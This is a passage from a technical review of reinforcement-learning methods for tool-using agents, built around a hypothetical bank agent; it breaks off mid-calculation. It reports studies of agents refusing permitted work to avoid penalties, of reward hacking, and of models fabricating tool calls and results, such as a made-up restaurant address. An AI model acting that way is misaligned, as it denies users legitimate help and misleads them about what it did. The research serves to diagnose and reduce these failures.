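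The same scaling can make a tiny reward dominate training. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents in simulated household tasks a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every rollout in a group failed the task, their rewards differed mainly in the bonus, and GRPO magnified that difference by dividing by the standard deviation. Bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all produced similarly large advantages, and in each case the agent learned to predict its surroundings almost perfectly but completed at most 1% of tasks. When Wang removed only the division, the success rate returned to that of agents trained without the bonus.

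*When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) derives the same result for a model penalised for unnecessary calls to image tools. If all rollouts in a group are correct and differ only in the number of unnecessary calls, the size of the penalty cancels out. The proposed remedy is to subtract the group's mean penalty without dividing by the standard deviation. With this change, the bank's violating rollout would score −8.75 for a penalty of 10 and −17.5 for a penalty of 20.

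### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

If the size of the penalty matters again, the bank has to choose it. Constrained optimisation lets the bank choose a limit instead:

maximise the average task reward, subject to violation rate ≤ limit

Training enforces the limit with a multiplier, λ, which is a penalty weight that changes as training proceeds:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (violation rate − limit))

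Suppose the limit is 1%, the step size is 0.5, and the agent breaks the rule in 9% of rollouts. Each update then adds 0.04 to λ, which would reach 1 after 25 updates if the violation rate stayed the same. When the rate drops below 1%, λ starts to fall and training gives more weight to the task.

An organisation can set several limits at once. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each rule written in temporal logic its own multiplier, which would suit the bank's rule about verifying identity first. *CAPO* (2026) limits an agent's excess tool use and its requests for human help, but it applies these limits when training a model that rewrites the agent's instructions, rather than when training the agent.

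A rising multiplier is no use if GRPO cancels it. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prevent this by normalising the task reward and each violation score separately, and only then combining them:

advantage = task weight × normalised task reward − rule weight × normalised violation score

Normalising a score means turning it into an advantage in the usual way, with that score's own mean and standard deviation. The weights always add up to 1, and exceeding the limit shifts weight from the task to the rule. For the eight payments with one needless look-up and one missing confirmation, the advantages are:

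| Task weight | Rule weight | Compliant and efficient | Compliant, needless look-up | No confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.38 | −1.13 | −1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.38 | −0.23 | −2.04 |

A higher rule weight now discourages the violation more strongly. However, the agent still learns nothing about the rule from a group in which every rollout breaks it, because the violation scores are all the same.

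The method is called Constrained GRPO, and its developers have tested it in a gridworld, on driving and on mathematics. None of these tests involved a tool-using agent or an organisation's written rules.

In the gridworld, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten board to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. When Girgis and colleagues added a fixed lava penalty to the reward before normalising, a weight of only 0.01 almost eliminated visits to lava. This fits the algebra, in which even a tiny penalty can have its full effect. Normalising the reward and penalty separately gave more gradual control, and the agent reached the goal more often.

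The limits were then set at 1% and the multipliers were allowed to adjust. With separate normalisation, violations rose towards the limit because crossing some lava helped the agent reach its goal. A bank should expect the same from a 1% limit on unconfirmed payments, since the agent may use the full 1%. If the bank never wants an unconfirmed payment, it needs a check that can block the tool call.

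In the driving test, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned short routes. Under the limits, it had to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and travel in the correct direction in 99% of cases.

| Method | Score, real scenes | Score, harder synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, with a reward of zero for any violation | 0.612 | 0.381 |
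| Constrained, scores added before normalising | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained, scores normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 |

PPO, an older method that trains a second model to estimate the expected reward, did slightly better than Constrained GRPO on the harder scenes. Constrained GRPO also missed its target, keeping the car on the drivable area in 92.8% of real scenes and 83.0% of synthetic ones. Training with the reward that dropped to zero after any violation left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the lost learning signal, because once a plan breaks one rule, nothing else about it affects the reward.

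In the mathematics test, the model had to keep its answers short without exceeding limits on wrong or badly formatted ones. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered 88.7% of problems correctly, close to PPO's 89.1%. GDPO, which also normalises rewards separately but uses fixed weights, reached 76.8% with much shorter answers.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested *GDPO* on tool calls, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, normalising the two rewards separately gave higher scores on both than ordinary GRPO. Removing only the division by the standard deviation, the change that fixed Wang's agents, gave equally correct calls but failed on the format.

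They also found that a model may pursue the easier of two rewards even when the harder one has a larger weight. They solve this by giving the easier reward only when the harder one passes a threshold. The bank could use this to withhold efficiency points from any rollout that breaks a rule.

### When the checker gets the violation rate wrong

A multiplier depends on the measured violation rate, so a biased checker can push it in the wrong direction. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, studied this with a small vision-language model that had to decline harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Both rates had a limit of 10%. A second model scored each response, giving a probability p that it helped with the harmful request. With a multiplier λ, the reward for a harmful request is

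reward = 1 − p − λp = 1 − (1 + λ)p

The factor (1 + λ) multiplies both the reward differences between rollouts and their standard deviation, so it cancels when ordinary GRPO divides one by the other. In the experiment, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm.

The scoring model caused a separate problem. On harmless requests, it reported an average refusal rate of 18% when the true rate was 2%. The measured rate was therefore above the limit even though the model rarely refused, and the multiplier for refusals kept rising. This discouraged refusals in general and weakened the limit on harmful answers. Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled responses from training. Averages over three runs show that both repairs were necessary:

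| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% |
| Limits and corrected scores, ordinary normalisation | 10.2% |
| Limits and separate normalisation, uncorrected scores | 7.6% |
| Limits, separate normalisation and corrected scores | 4.8% |

The best version refused at most 2% of 400 harmless requests. Telling the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful answers to 5.0%, but the model then refused 7.3% of the same harmless requests.

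Han also deliberately inflated or deflated the scores without changing their order. Inflated scores drove both multipliers to their maximum of 10. Deflated scores left them at zero, so the limits had no effect. For the bank, a judge that misses violations would have a similar effect to deflated scores. If the judge caught only one violation in five and raised no false alarms, a true violation rate of 5% would be measured as 1%. With a limit of 1%, the multiplier would stop rising while the agent still broke the rule in 5% of rollouts.

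The bank could estimate the true rate by having staff label a random sample of rollouts. The sample should include rollouts from all stages of training, because in this experiment the error in the harm scores changed as the model learned.

### A clinical agent that should have referred more patients

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test to the bank's escalation rule, a simulated general practice built from real patient records. An agent questions the patient, examines them and orders tests, then either treats them or refers them to a specialist. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, with ordinary GRPO and with Constrained GRPO.

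| | Before training | GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary referrals missed | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Patients referred unnecessarily | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |

The test set had 201 patients who needed a referral and 284 who did not. The constrained version missed three fewer necessary referrals than ordinary GRPO and made seven fewer unnecessary ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Both methods missed more than four in five necessary referrals.

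This may be partly because the agent rarely referred anyone before training. If it refers a patient who needs a referral in 10% of attempts, 43% of groups of eight attempts contain no referral for GRPO to reinforce.

The constraint also counted a missed referral and an unnecessary one as the same error, so it did not specifically require fewer missed referrals. Because the limit was zero, the multiplier could only rise. The researchers capped it at 6 to keep training stable, and once it reached the cap it would have acted as a fixed penalty. A bank that cares more about missed referrals than unnecessary ones should set a separate limit for each.

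### How a penalty teaches an agent to do nothing

The size of a penalty matters more when some rollouts turn the customer away. Suppose that four of the eight attempts pay correctly, two pay without confirmation and two refuse to pay. A payment earns 3 points, minus any penalty, and a refusal earns nothing. Under ordinary GRPO, the advantages are:

| Penalty | Pays with confirmation | Refuses to pay | Pays without confirmation |
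|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.94 | −0.47 | −1.41 |
| 10 | +0.80 | +0.06 | −1.65 |
| 20 | +0.69 | +0.33 | −1.71 |

Training discourages refusals when the penalty is 5, but at 10 the two violations pull the mean reward below zero, so refusing earns more than average and training slightly reinforces it. A penalty of 20 reinforces it more. Separate normalisation also reinforces refusals in this group once the rule weight is more than three times the task weight. Preference training can likewise make an agent avoid tools it is allowed to use.

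The problem is worse without a task reward. A correct payment and a refusal both score zero, so an agent that sometimes fails to ask for confirmation can avoid penalties only by never paying.

An agent penalised only for mistakes can avoid every penalty by attempting nothing. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. They demonstrated it with a 30-billion-parameter model that proves theorems step by step. When the only reward signal was a penalty for each invalid step, success fell to almost zero in all three runs. Adding credit for useful steps helped in one of three runs, but the other two still collapsed.

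### Penalising the step instead of the whole rollout

RLVP is a training method designed to avoid this problem. Li works at Pine AI, whose agents make phone calls and deal with customer service on a person's behalf.

The method scores each rollout in two ways. An outcome reward applies to the whole rollout, as in ordinary GRPO. A program also checks each action against the situation just before it, penalising actions that break a rule and crediting those that fulfil a requirement. Training normalises the two kinds of score separately before combining them.

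At the bank, a `send_money` call without confirmation would receive the penalty, but the agent's earlier request for a one-time code would not. Asking the customer to confirm would receive a credit. These penalties and credits also produce a learning signal when the payment succeeds in all eight rollouts or fails in all eight, provided the rollouts differ in how well they follow the rules.

Li and Shi give four rules for designing penalties:

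1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, not a lack of progress. An agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward, so that the agent has a reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant step.
4. Make sure that the compliant step occurs during training and that the agent cannot fake it.

To meet the last requirement, they add a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour. Once the agent complies reliably, they phase out the penalties and credits.

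In one experiment, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but left the file unchanged. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions included the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes, because there were no successful attempts to reinforce. After the researchers added a single demonstration, the trained agent succeeded on every test task. A demonstration could also help the bank when its agent pays without asking in all eight rollouts.

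The first design rule fits some of the bank's rules better than others. If the agent skips a confirmation, the violation can be checked when it makes the payment. But if the agent tells a customer with a $6,000 bill that it can't help, and never calls `escalate_to_human`, there is no forbidden call to penalise. The bank would need to reward the escalation, either as a credit or as part of the outcome.

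### What RLVP achieved

In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on the outcome broke a rule in nearly every episode. The rules required them, for example, to read a file before changing it and not to repeat a request that had just been refused. With the full method, almost all episodes were free of violations and task success stayed high.

The more realistic test used TerminalBench, where agents run commands on a real computer system. A violation here meant a destructive action such as deleting files or a database. Averages over five runs with a model of 4 billion parameters were:

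| | Outcome reward only | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by 82%, and the agent did not achieve this by doing nothing. But it completed very few tasks with either method, and the difference in completion was within the variation between runs. Training can therefore make a weak agent less destructive, but Li and Shi acknowledge that this result can't show whether an agent that usually succeeds would keep succeeding under the same penalties.

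An agent can become more active without becoming more successful. In a software-repair experiment, productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but the agent fixed essentially no bugs. Part of the rise occurred because the agent earned reward for running tests and editing code.

### Are bad moves easier to verify than progress?

Li and Shi argue that software can easily detect a bad move but usually can't determine whether an agent is getting closer to its goal. Developers should therefore use automatic checks mainly to penalise bad moves.

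Results from software repair support this. An obvious measure of progress is the share of failing tests that the agent has fixed, but two thirds of the 48 repair tasks examined had only one failing test, so this measure could not show partial progress. On the other tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model fixed no tests in 156 attempts. A program could still detect when the model repeated a failed command.

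Theorem proving is a counterexample. Proof software checks each step and counts the remaining goals, so progress is easy to measure. Rewarding that progress brought a model with 4 billion parameters to 90% success in an average of 4.4 training rounds, versus 7.0 with the outcome reward alone. Much of the bank's work is similar, because its systems record when the customer is verified, when the agent reads the account and when the payment goes through.

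Bad moves can also be hard to define. On τ-bench's airline tasks, penalties for breaking general rules about order, such as confirming before a call, led the agent to stop making risky calls within a few training rounds. This suggests that an outcome reward does not always prevent inaction. Penalties based on the airline's own policy, such as not changing a basic-economy booking, avoided this problem but did not beat training on the outcome alone. In one comparison, the average task reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the policy's rules. Li and Shi explain that the hard part is working out which permitted change the customer wants, which rules about forbidden actions cannot settle. They measured task reward, not compliance, so the penalties may still have reduced violations.

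Even an accurate judge may not be good enough for training. In a simulated consumer-service task, a small model judged its own actions. It found every violation that a rule-checking program found, and 94% of its reports were correct. After training on its own judgements, the model still committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 after training on the program's. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the model's false alarms. The model completed no tasks when trained on its own judgements and an average of 33% when trained on the program's, although the spread across the three runs with the program suggests that one succeeded and two failed.

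The claim therefore holds best for rules that a program can check exactly, such as the bank's payment limit. The researchers chose their penalties by hand with such rules in mind. Hong and colleagues' count for τ²-bench suggests that these rules are common in customer service. The claim doesn't extend to the bank's ban on investment recommendations, where the main difficulty is recognising a breach.

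## Whether training reduces invented tool calls

Studies have reached conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning makes invented tool calls rarer. In Liu's financial-advice agent, the rate fell from about 8% to under 1%, while in another experiment GRPO raised it from 35% to 90%. Both results can be right because the conditions differed. Liu's agent apparently had a suitable tool for every question, and software rejected any tool name it didn't recognise. The other experiment tested agents that had no suitable tool and had never been rewarded for saying so.

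### Training that made invention more common

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimpleToolHalluBench, a test built from 296 tools. For each tool, a language model wrote two requests that only that tool could fulfil, and the researchers then withheld the tool. The agent has either no tools (the no-tool test) or one irrelevant tool (the distractor test), such as a calculator when the request is about the weather. In both tests, the agent should say that the necessary tool isn't available.

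A judging model counted a response as invented if the agent called a missing tool, claimed to have it, or answered the question without it. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was asked to look up a restaurant's address with `get_restaurant_address`, which it did not have. It replied that it had used the tool and found the restaurant at "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

The researchers then trained this model with GRPO on synthetic tasks that require several tool calls, with a reward based only on the outcome. They also tried two remedies on the model trained with written reasoning, which appear in the last two rows:

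| Model | Invented, no tool | Invented, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| GRPO without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| GRPO with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Same, plus an instruction in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, plus preference optimisation | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

After training, the agent's score on a separate test of multi-turn tool calling rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, and its scores on two tests of instruction-following fell by less than three points. An organisation that tracked only those scores would have concluded that training had worked.

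Yin and colleagues also trained the same model on school-level mathematics word problems, which involved no tools. Both invention rates still rose as training went on.

The tests are harsher than ordinary use. Every request in the no-tool test names the missing tool, which implies that it exists, whereas a bank customer would ask for a refund without mentioning `refund_fee`. The distractor requests describe only what the user needs, but the agent's instructions cover how to make calls and not how to decline. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a bank's agent would invent a tool call.

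### Is written reasoning the cause?

Yin and colleagues conclude that inventing tools is more closely associated with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. Their main evidence is that invention rose only slightly in a training run without written reasoning that used the same data, reward and settings. They also tested a version of Qwen that had learned to reason by imitating the much larger model DeepSeek-R1. This version invented tools in 74.3% of no-tool requests, compared with 34.8% for the standard version.

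Some Qwen3 models let users switch reasoning on or off, so comparing the two modes requires no further training. With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate in the distractor test rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. In the no-tool test it rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of four requests.

However, the GRPO run without reasoning also learned much less about the task. Its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the run with reasoning reached 0.45. Across all five rows of the table, higher task reward goes with more invented tool calls. The results therefore also fit a simpler explanation, which is that learning to solve tasks by calling tools makes an agent more likely to call them when it shouldn't. The researchers saved the model every 100 training steps, so they could test this by comparing the two runs when each had a reward of 0.28.

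Training can also make an agent overuse the tools it does have. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), training Qwen2.5-7B with outcome rewards on mathematics problems raised its average number of tool-calling turns from 2.2 to 6.8, which was above the researchers' estimate of the most a correct solution would need.

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that the reward in mathematics training teaches a model to always produce an answer, and that the model carries this habit over to requests it can't fulfil. A correct number earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Because a guess is sometimes right, the model earns more on average by guessing than by saying "I can't tell".

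The synthetic tool tasks have the same bias, because each one comes with the tools needed to solve it. The explanation is plausible, but Ravikumar did not test it experimentally. It also doesn't explain why the GRPO runs with and without reasoning differed so much when both used the same reward, unless the run without reasoning had learned less.

### Evidence from larger models

Yin and colleagues also compared standard and reasoning versions of larger models:

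| Models compared | Invented, no tool | Invented, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard → reasoning | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard → reasoning | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, standard → reasoning (1T) | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The reasoning version did worse in every pair, but the increases for the three largest models were under 10 points, far smaller than in the GRPO experiment. The pairs are released models rather than controlled training runs, so the two versions may differ in other ways. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

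No independent group appears to have repeated the controlled experiment on a larger model. According to a January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, it is unsettled whether reasoning models hallucinate more in general once they have been through every stage of training.

### What the model's internal activity shows

To look for a cause, Yin and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after mathematics training, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics questions, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. They suggest that the mathematics training disrupted how the model processes tool requests.

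The paper's appendix weakens this explanation. After GRPO on tool tasks, the model's activity changed by similar amounts on tool and mathematics inputs, with scores falling to about 0.86–0.88 in the early layers. This model invented tools in 90–100% of requests, yet its activity on tool inputs had apparently changed less than that of the model trained on mathematics. The two comparisons used different tool requests, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they provide little evidence that a larger internal change means more invention.

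Yin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell correct responses from invented ones using the model's internal activity. In the later layers it was correct about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a weak signal, and the activity may be a result of the model's decision to invent a tool rather than the cause. They acknowledge that they don't have a full causal account. A stronger test would change the activity directly and see whether the model invents fewer tools.

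### Two remedies that fell short

The simplest remedy was to add a sentence to the agent's instructions: "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." This reduced invented tool calls by less than three points in either test. The result is discouraging for organisations that rely on instructions, but the model tested was a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 and may be a poor guide to how current models respond.

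Preference optimisation worked better. In some training pairs, the necessary tool was unavailable, and the preferred response said the tool was missing while the rejected one made up a call and its result. Other pairs were meant to stop the agent from becoming too cautious. In these, the tool was available, and the preferred response used it while the rejected one refused to help.

The rate of invented tool calls in the no-tool test fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, still well above the original 34.8%. The task reward also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34, losing about half of GRPO's gain. Tests of two remedies on one small model are not enough to establish Yin and colleagues' view that this trade-off is unavoidable.

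### Rejecting unknown tool names

Liu credits the fall from about 8% to under 1% to three measures:

1. The agent's instructions list every valid tool and its schema at each step.
2. Before running a call, software looks up the tool's name and returns an error if it isn't on the list.
3. About 5% of the supervised fine-tuning examples show an agent calling an unknown tool, reading the error and choosing a valid tool instead.

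If the bank's agent called `refund_fee`, it would receive an error like this:

```json
{
  "error": "unknown_tool",
  "valid_tools": [
    "get_account",
    "search_policy",
    "send_money",
    "escalate_to_human"
  ]
}
```

This check is exact, takes little compute and needs no training. Even if the agent still called an invented tool in 8% of requests, none of those calls would run. The check also makes the figure of under 1% hard to interpret, because Liu doesn't say whether it counts every call to an invented tool that the model wrote or only those left after the agent had a chance to correct itself.

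Liu also didn't test the three measures separately. The fine-tuning examples alone can't explain the fall, since the agent had already learned from them when its rate was 8%. GRPO probably contributed, because ToolRLA's reward gives no correctness points to a rollout that contains an unknown tool, even if the agent recovers.

A name check doesn't catch most other errors. Of 200 failures that Liu analysed after training, 18 involved an invented tool name, while 78 involved a wrong argument value, often a badly formatted identifier or date. The check can't stop an agent from calling a real but irrelevant tool, and it wouldn't have caught the made-up restaurant address, because the model never made a formal call.

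The results also give little evidence of what the agent does when no tool fits. ToolRLA's correctness score divides by the number of tools a question requires, so it is undefined for a question that requires none. The training questions therefore seem to have all had a suitable tool, and the test questions probably did too.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can reduce tool errors when the right tool is present. The models in the study could crop and enlarge parts of an image. Training steadily reduced how often using this tool spoiled an answer the model would otherwise have got right. It did much less to help the models use the tool to correct their mistakes.

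### Letting the agent defer or ask

An agent that can only call tools or finish has no good option when a detail is missing. In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also let the agent look for a different tool or talk to the user. If a customer writes "pay my plumber", a bank's agent could then ask for the plumber's name and the amount.

The Relign method has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 tasks. The researchers left 4,000 unchanged, replaced the tools with unsuitable ones in 3,000, and removed a necessary detail from the other 3,000. In the altered tasks, the example response switches tools or asks the user. The second stage is preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer a correct call over switching tools or asking the user, and to prefer either of those over an invented call.

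The researchers tested the method on 958 tasks, of which 348 were ordinary, 262 lacked a necessary detail and 348 had only unsuitable tools. They counted a task as reliably completed only if the result didn't depend on an invented call. Their definition of an invented call also includes unsuitable, badly formatted and needlessly repeated calls. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Training | Invented calls | Tasks reliably completed |
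|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on tool use | 50.8% | 65.3% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, one reward per rollout | 50.5% | 65.3% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, rewards for each step | 52.9% | 65.7% |
| Plus preference pairs only | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| Plus examples of deferring only | 23.4% | 69.6% |
| Plus both stages of Relign | 14.6% | 77.2% |

The two reinforcement-learning methods hardly changed the rate of invented calls. Most of the improvement came from examples of deferring. Preference pairs did little without these examples, perhaps because the model rarely deferred before seeing them and so produced few such responses to prefer. Two other small models improved by similar amounts with the full method.

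Adding more ordinary examples didn't reduce invented calls either. When Xu and colleagues increased the number from 1,000 to 5,000, the model completed more tasks but invented calls just as often or slightly more often. They suggest that the examples included too few tasks that could not be completed.

Relign reduced invented tool calls while improving task success, so the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found is not inevitable. However, Relign started with a model that had only been through ordinary fine-tuning, while Yin and colleagues were trying to repair one in which GRPO had already raised the rate of invented calls to 90%.

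GPT-4o both labelled the preference pairs and judged the test, so part of Relign's gain may come from learning what GPT-4o accepts. GPT-4o's judgements matched people's 92.7% of the time. On a separate benchmark with three groups of tools, the rate of invented tool calls fell from 10–12% to 6–8%, which suggests the improvement is real but smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

### When a tool's name changes

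Qi and colleagues retested Relign and four other methods after changing the definition of the correct tool. They used about 1,000 requests, each in six versions, and a correct call was always possible. For Qwen3.5-9B, the error rates were:

| Version of the tools | Before Relign | After Relign |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| New tool name | 47.5% | 51.0% |
| Reworded description | 29.3% | 32.1% |
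| New argument names | 43.4% | 42.8% |
| All three changes | 56.8% | 62.2% |
| Similar-looking tools added | 36.0% | 37.9% |
| Average | 38.7% | 39.4% |

The rows with new argument names include argument errors as well as wrong tools. Relign nearly halved the errors with the original definition but increased them in four of the other five versions.

Qi and colleagues call this pattern hallucination escape. On average, the five methods reduced errors by 8 points with the original definitions and increased them by about 2.7 points in each of the other versions. None of the methods used reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how an agent trained with GRPO would respond to the same changes.

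The average weights all six versions equally. A bank that rarely changes its tools would mostly see the benefit in the first row, though that would no longer apply once someone renamed a tool. In another test, Qi and colleagues kept the definitions fixed and used pairs of requests that needed different tools from the same list. Relign sometimes fixed one request and broke the other, but total errors still fell from 93 to 80 out of 240.

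The cause seems to be that training strengthens the models' existing bias towards certain tool names. When the researchers removed the tool list, the models produced their most common tool names more consistently after training than before, by 4 to 14 percentage points depending on the method. The methods that raised this consistency most had the worst average results.

The researchers then tested this explanation on a method that adds a fixed adjustment to Llama's internal activity. When they removed the part that strengthened the preferred names, the method kept 4.7 points of its original 7.6-point improvement, and the average error rate fell by 0.5 points instead of rising by 0.7. This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of internal activity, because they changed the suspected factor and measured the result, but it covers only one method and one model.

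One remedy is to vary the tools' names during training. A method that does this reduced Llama's errors on renamed tools from 50.4% to 35.3%. But errors rose from 31.5% to 35.2% when the researchers reworded the tools' descriptions, which the training had not varied. The bank could vary the names and descriptions in its sandbox, along with the argument names and the other tools on the list.

Qi and colleagues propose EscapeGuard, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It detects when the model's expectations conflict with the tool list, then increases the model's attention to the tool definitions. It reduced Qwen3.5-9B's average error rate from 38.7% to 15.6%. EscapeGuard needs access to the model's internal activity, so an organisation that rents a closed model could not add it.

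EscapeGuard also helps when only unsuitable tools are available, though less. On Xu and colleagues' 348 tasks of this kind, it reduced Qwen3.5-9B's wrong calls from 37.4% to 26.3%.

Qi and colleagues tested four recent models without reasoning. Even the best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, made a wrong or invalid call in 28.4% of requests when the tool's name, description and arguments had all changed.

### Why the results differ

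The main experiments differ in what the agent could do, what its training covered and what software caught:

| Experiment | Suitable tool in the test? | Did training favour declining or asking? | Did software reject unknown names? | Invented calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, GRPO on tool tasks | Never | No | No | Rose sharply |
| Yin and colleagues, preference pairs after GRPO | Never | Yes | No | Fell, but stayed above the original rate |
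| Liu, full system | Apparently always | Only to comply with rules | Yes | Fell to under 1% |
| Xu and colleagues, reinforcement learning | In about two thirds of tasks | No | No | Hardly changed |
| Xu and colleagues, Relign | In about two thirds of tasks | Yes | No | Fell sharply |
| Qi and colleagues, retest of Relign | Always, often with a changed definition | Yes | No | Fell with the original definition, rose with most others |

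Much of the difference between Liu's results and those of Yin and colleagues comes from whether a suitable tool is present. An agent can get better at choosing among its tools while getting worse at noticing that none of them fits. This happened to the model trained by Yin and colleagues, since its ordinary tool-calling score improved. It might also have happened to Liu's agent, but the test apparently had no questions without a suitable tool, so it would not have shown this.

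**Whether training favours declining** is the explanation that fits the widest range of results. Agents invented fewer tool calls when training included examples or preference pairs in which the agent admitted a problem or asked for help. They invented as many or more when reinforcement learning rewarded only completed tasks. The earlier results of Lv and colleagues, on agents whose essential tool had failed, fit the same pattern. However, all the successful remedies used examples or preference pairs, so they don't show that GRPO would work as well with a reward for declining.

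**Whether software rejects unknown tool names** affects what the numbers mean. Yin and colleagues counted what the model wrote without giving it a chance to correct itself, while Liu's agent received an error and could try again. The bank should record how many unknown calls run, to see how well it is protected. It should also record how many its agent writes, because only that count shows whether training has changed the agent.

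The timing of the training also matters. Before GRPO, the model tested by Yin and colleagues responded correctly to 45.3% of the distractor requests. If that rate applied to every request, more than 99% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one correct response for GRPO to reinforce. After training on solvable tasks, the model responded correctly to none of the 296 requests, so a reward for declining would have had no correct responses to reinforce. The bank should therefore include tasks with missing tools from the start of GRPO, or add examples of declining before it tries to repair an agent that never declines.

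### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could train four copies of a current model with GRPO. Two would write out their reasoning and two would not. In each pair, one copy would train only on solvable tasks. The other would train on a mix in which 30% of the tasks lack a necessary tool, and it would earn full reward for honestly saying that such a task can't be done.

All four copies would then get the same requests under four conditions, with the right tool, a renamed tool, an irrelevant tool or no tool. The requests should not name the missing tool. The researchers should compare the copies at points in training where they do equally well on solvable tasks, so that the effect of faster learning isn't mistaken for the effect of reasoning.

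If the main cause is the lack of a reward for declining, invented tool calls should increase only in the two copies trained entirely on solvable tasks. If the main cause is reasoning, they should increase in both copies that reason, including the one that has learned to decline. If agents invent more calls as they get better at using tools, all four copies should invent calls about equally often at the same level of task success.

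The name check needs its own comparison. The researchers could train two more copies of the agent, one that receives an error after calling an unknown tool and one whose rollout ends, and then test both with the check switched off. If the first copy invents fewer tools, it has learned from the errors. If the two do equally well, the check protects the organisation's systems but doesn't improve the agent.

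## Confident wrong advice and rewards for admitting uncertainty

Wrong advice can cost an organisation money even when all its records are correct. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had relied on wrong advice from its chatbot.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because it did not allow retroactive claims. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with the correct rule.

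Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

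Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the case is evidence of the cost of wrong advice but not of how to train an agent. Checks on tool calls and final records would miss such a mistake, so the reward has to depend on whether the agent's statements are true and whether it admits what it doesn't know.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent whether she will get her money back if she pays the wrong company. The agent earns 1 for a correct answer and −c for a wrong one. It earns 0 for abstaining, which means saying that it doesn't know or passing the case to a person. If its chance of being right is p, then

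expected reward for answering = p − (1 − p) × c

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which happens when

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer, c, is 0, the threshold is 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores more on average than "I don't know". If c is 3, the threshold is 75%. An agent with a 60% chance of being right would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain.

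The bank can choose c from its own costs. If a correct answer saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs $45 on average, c is 9 and the agent should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which can cancel the size of a penalty, but it preserves this threshold. Suppose that in eight rollouts the agent answers the refund question correctly five times, answers wrongly twice and abstains once. The advantages are:

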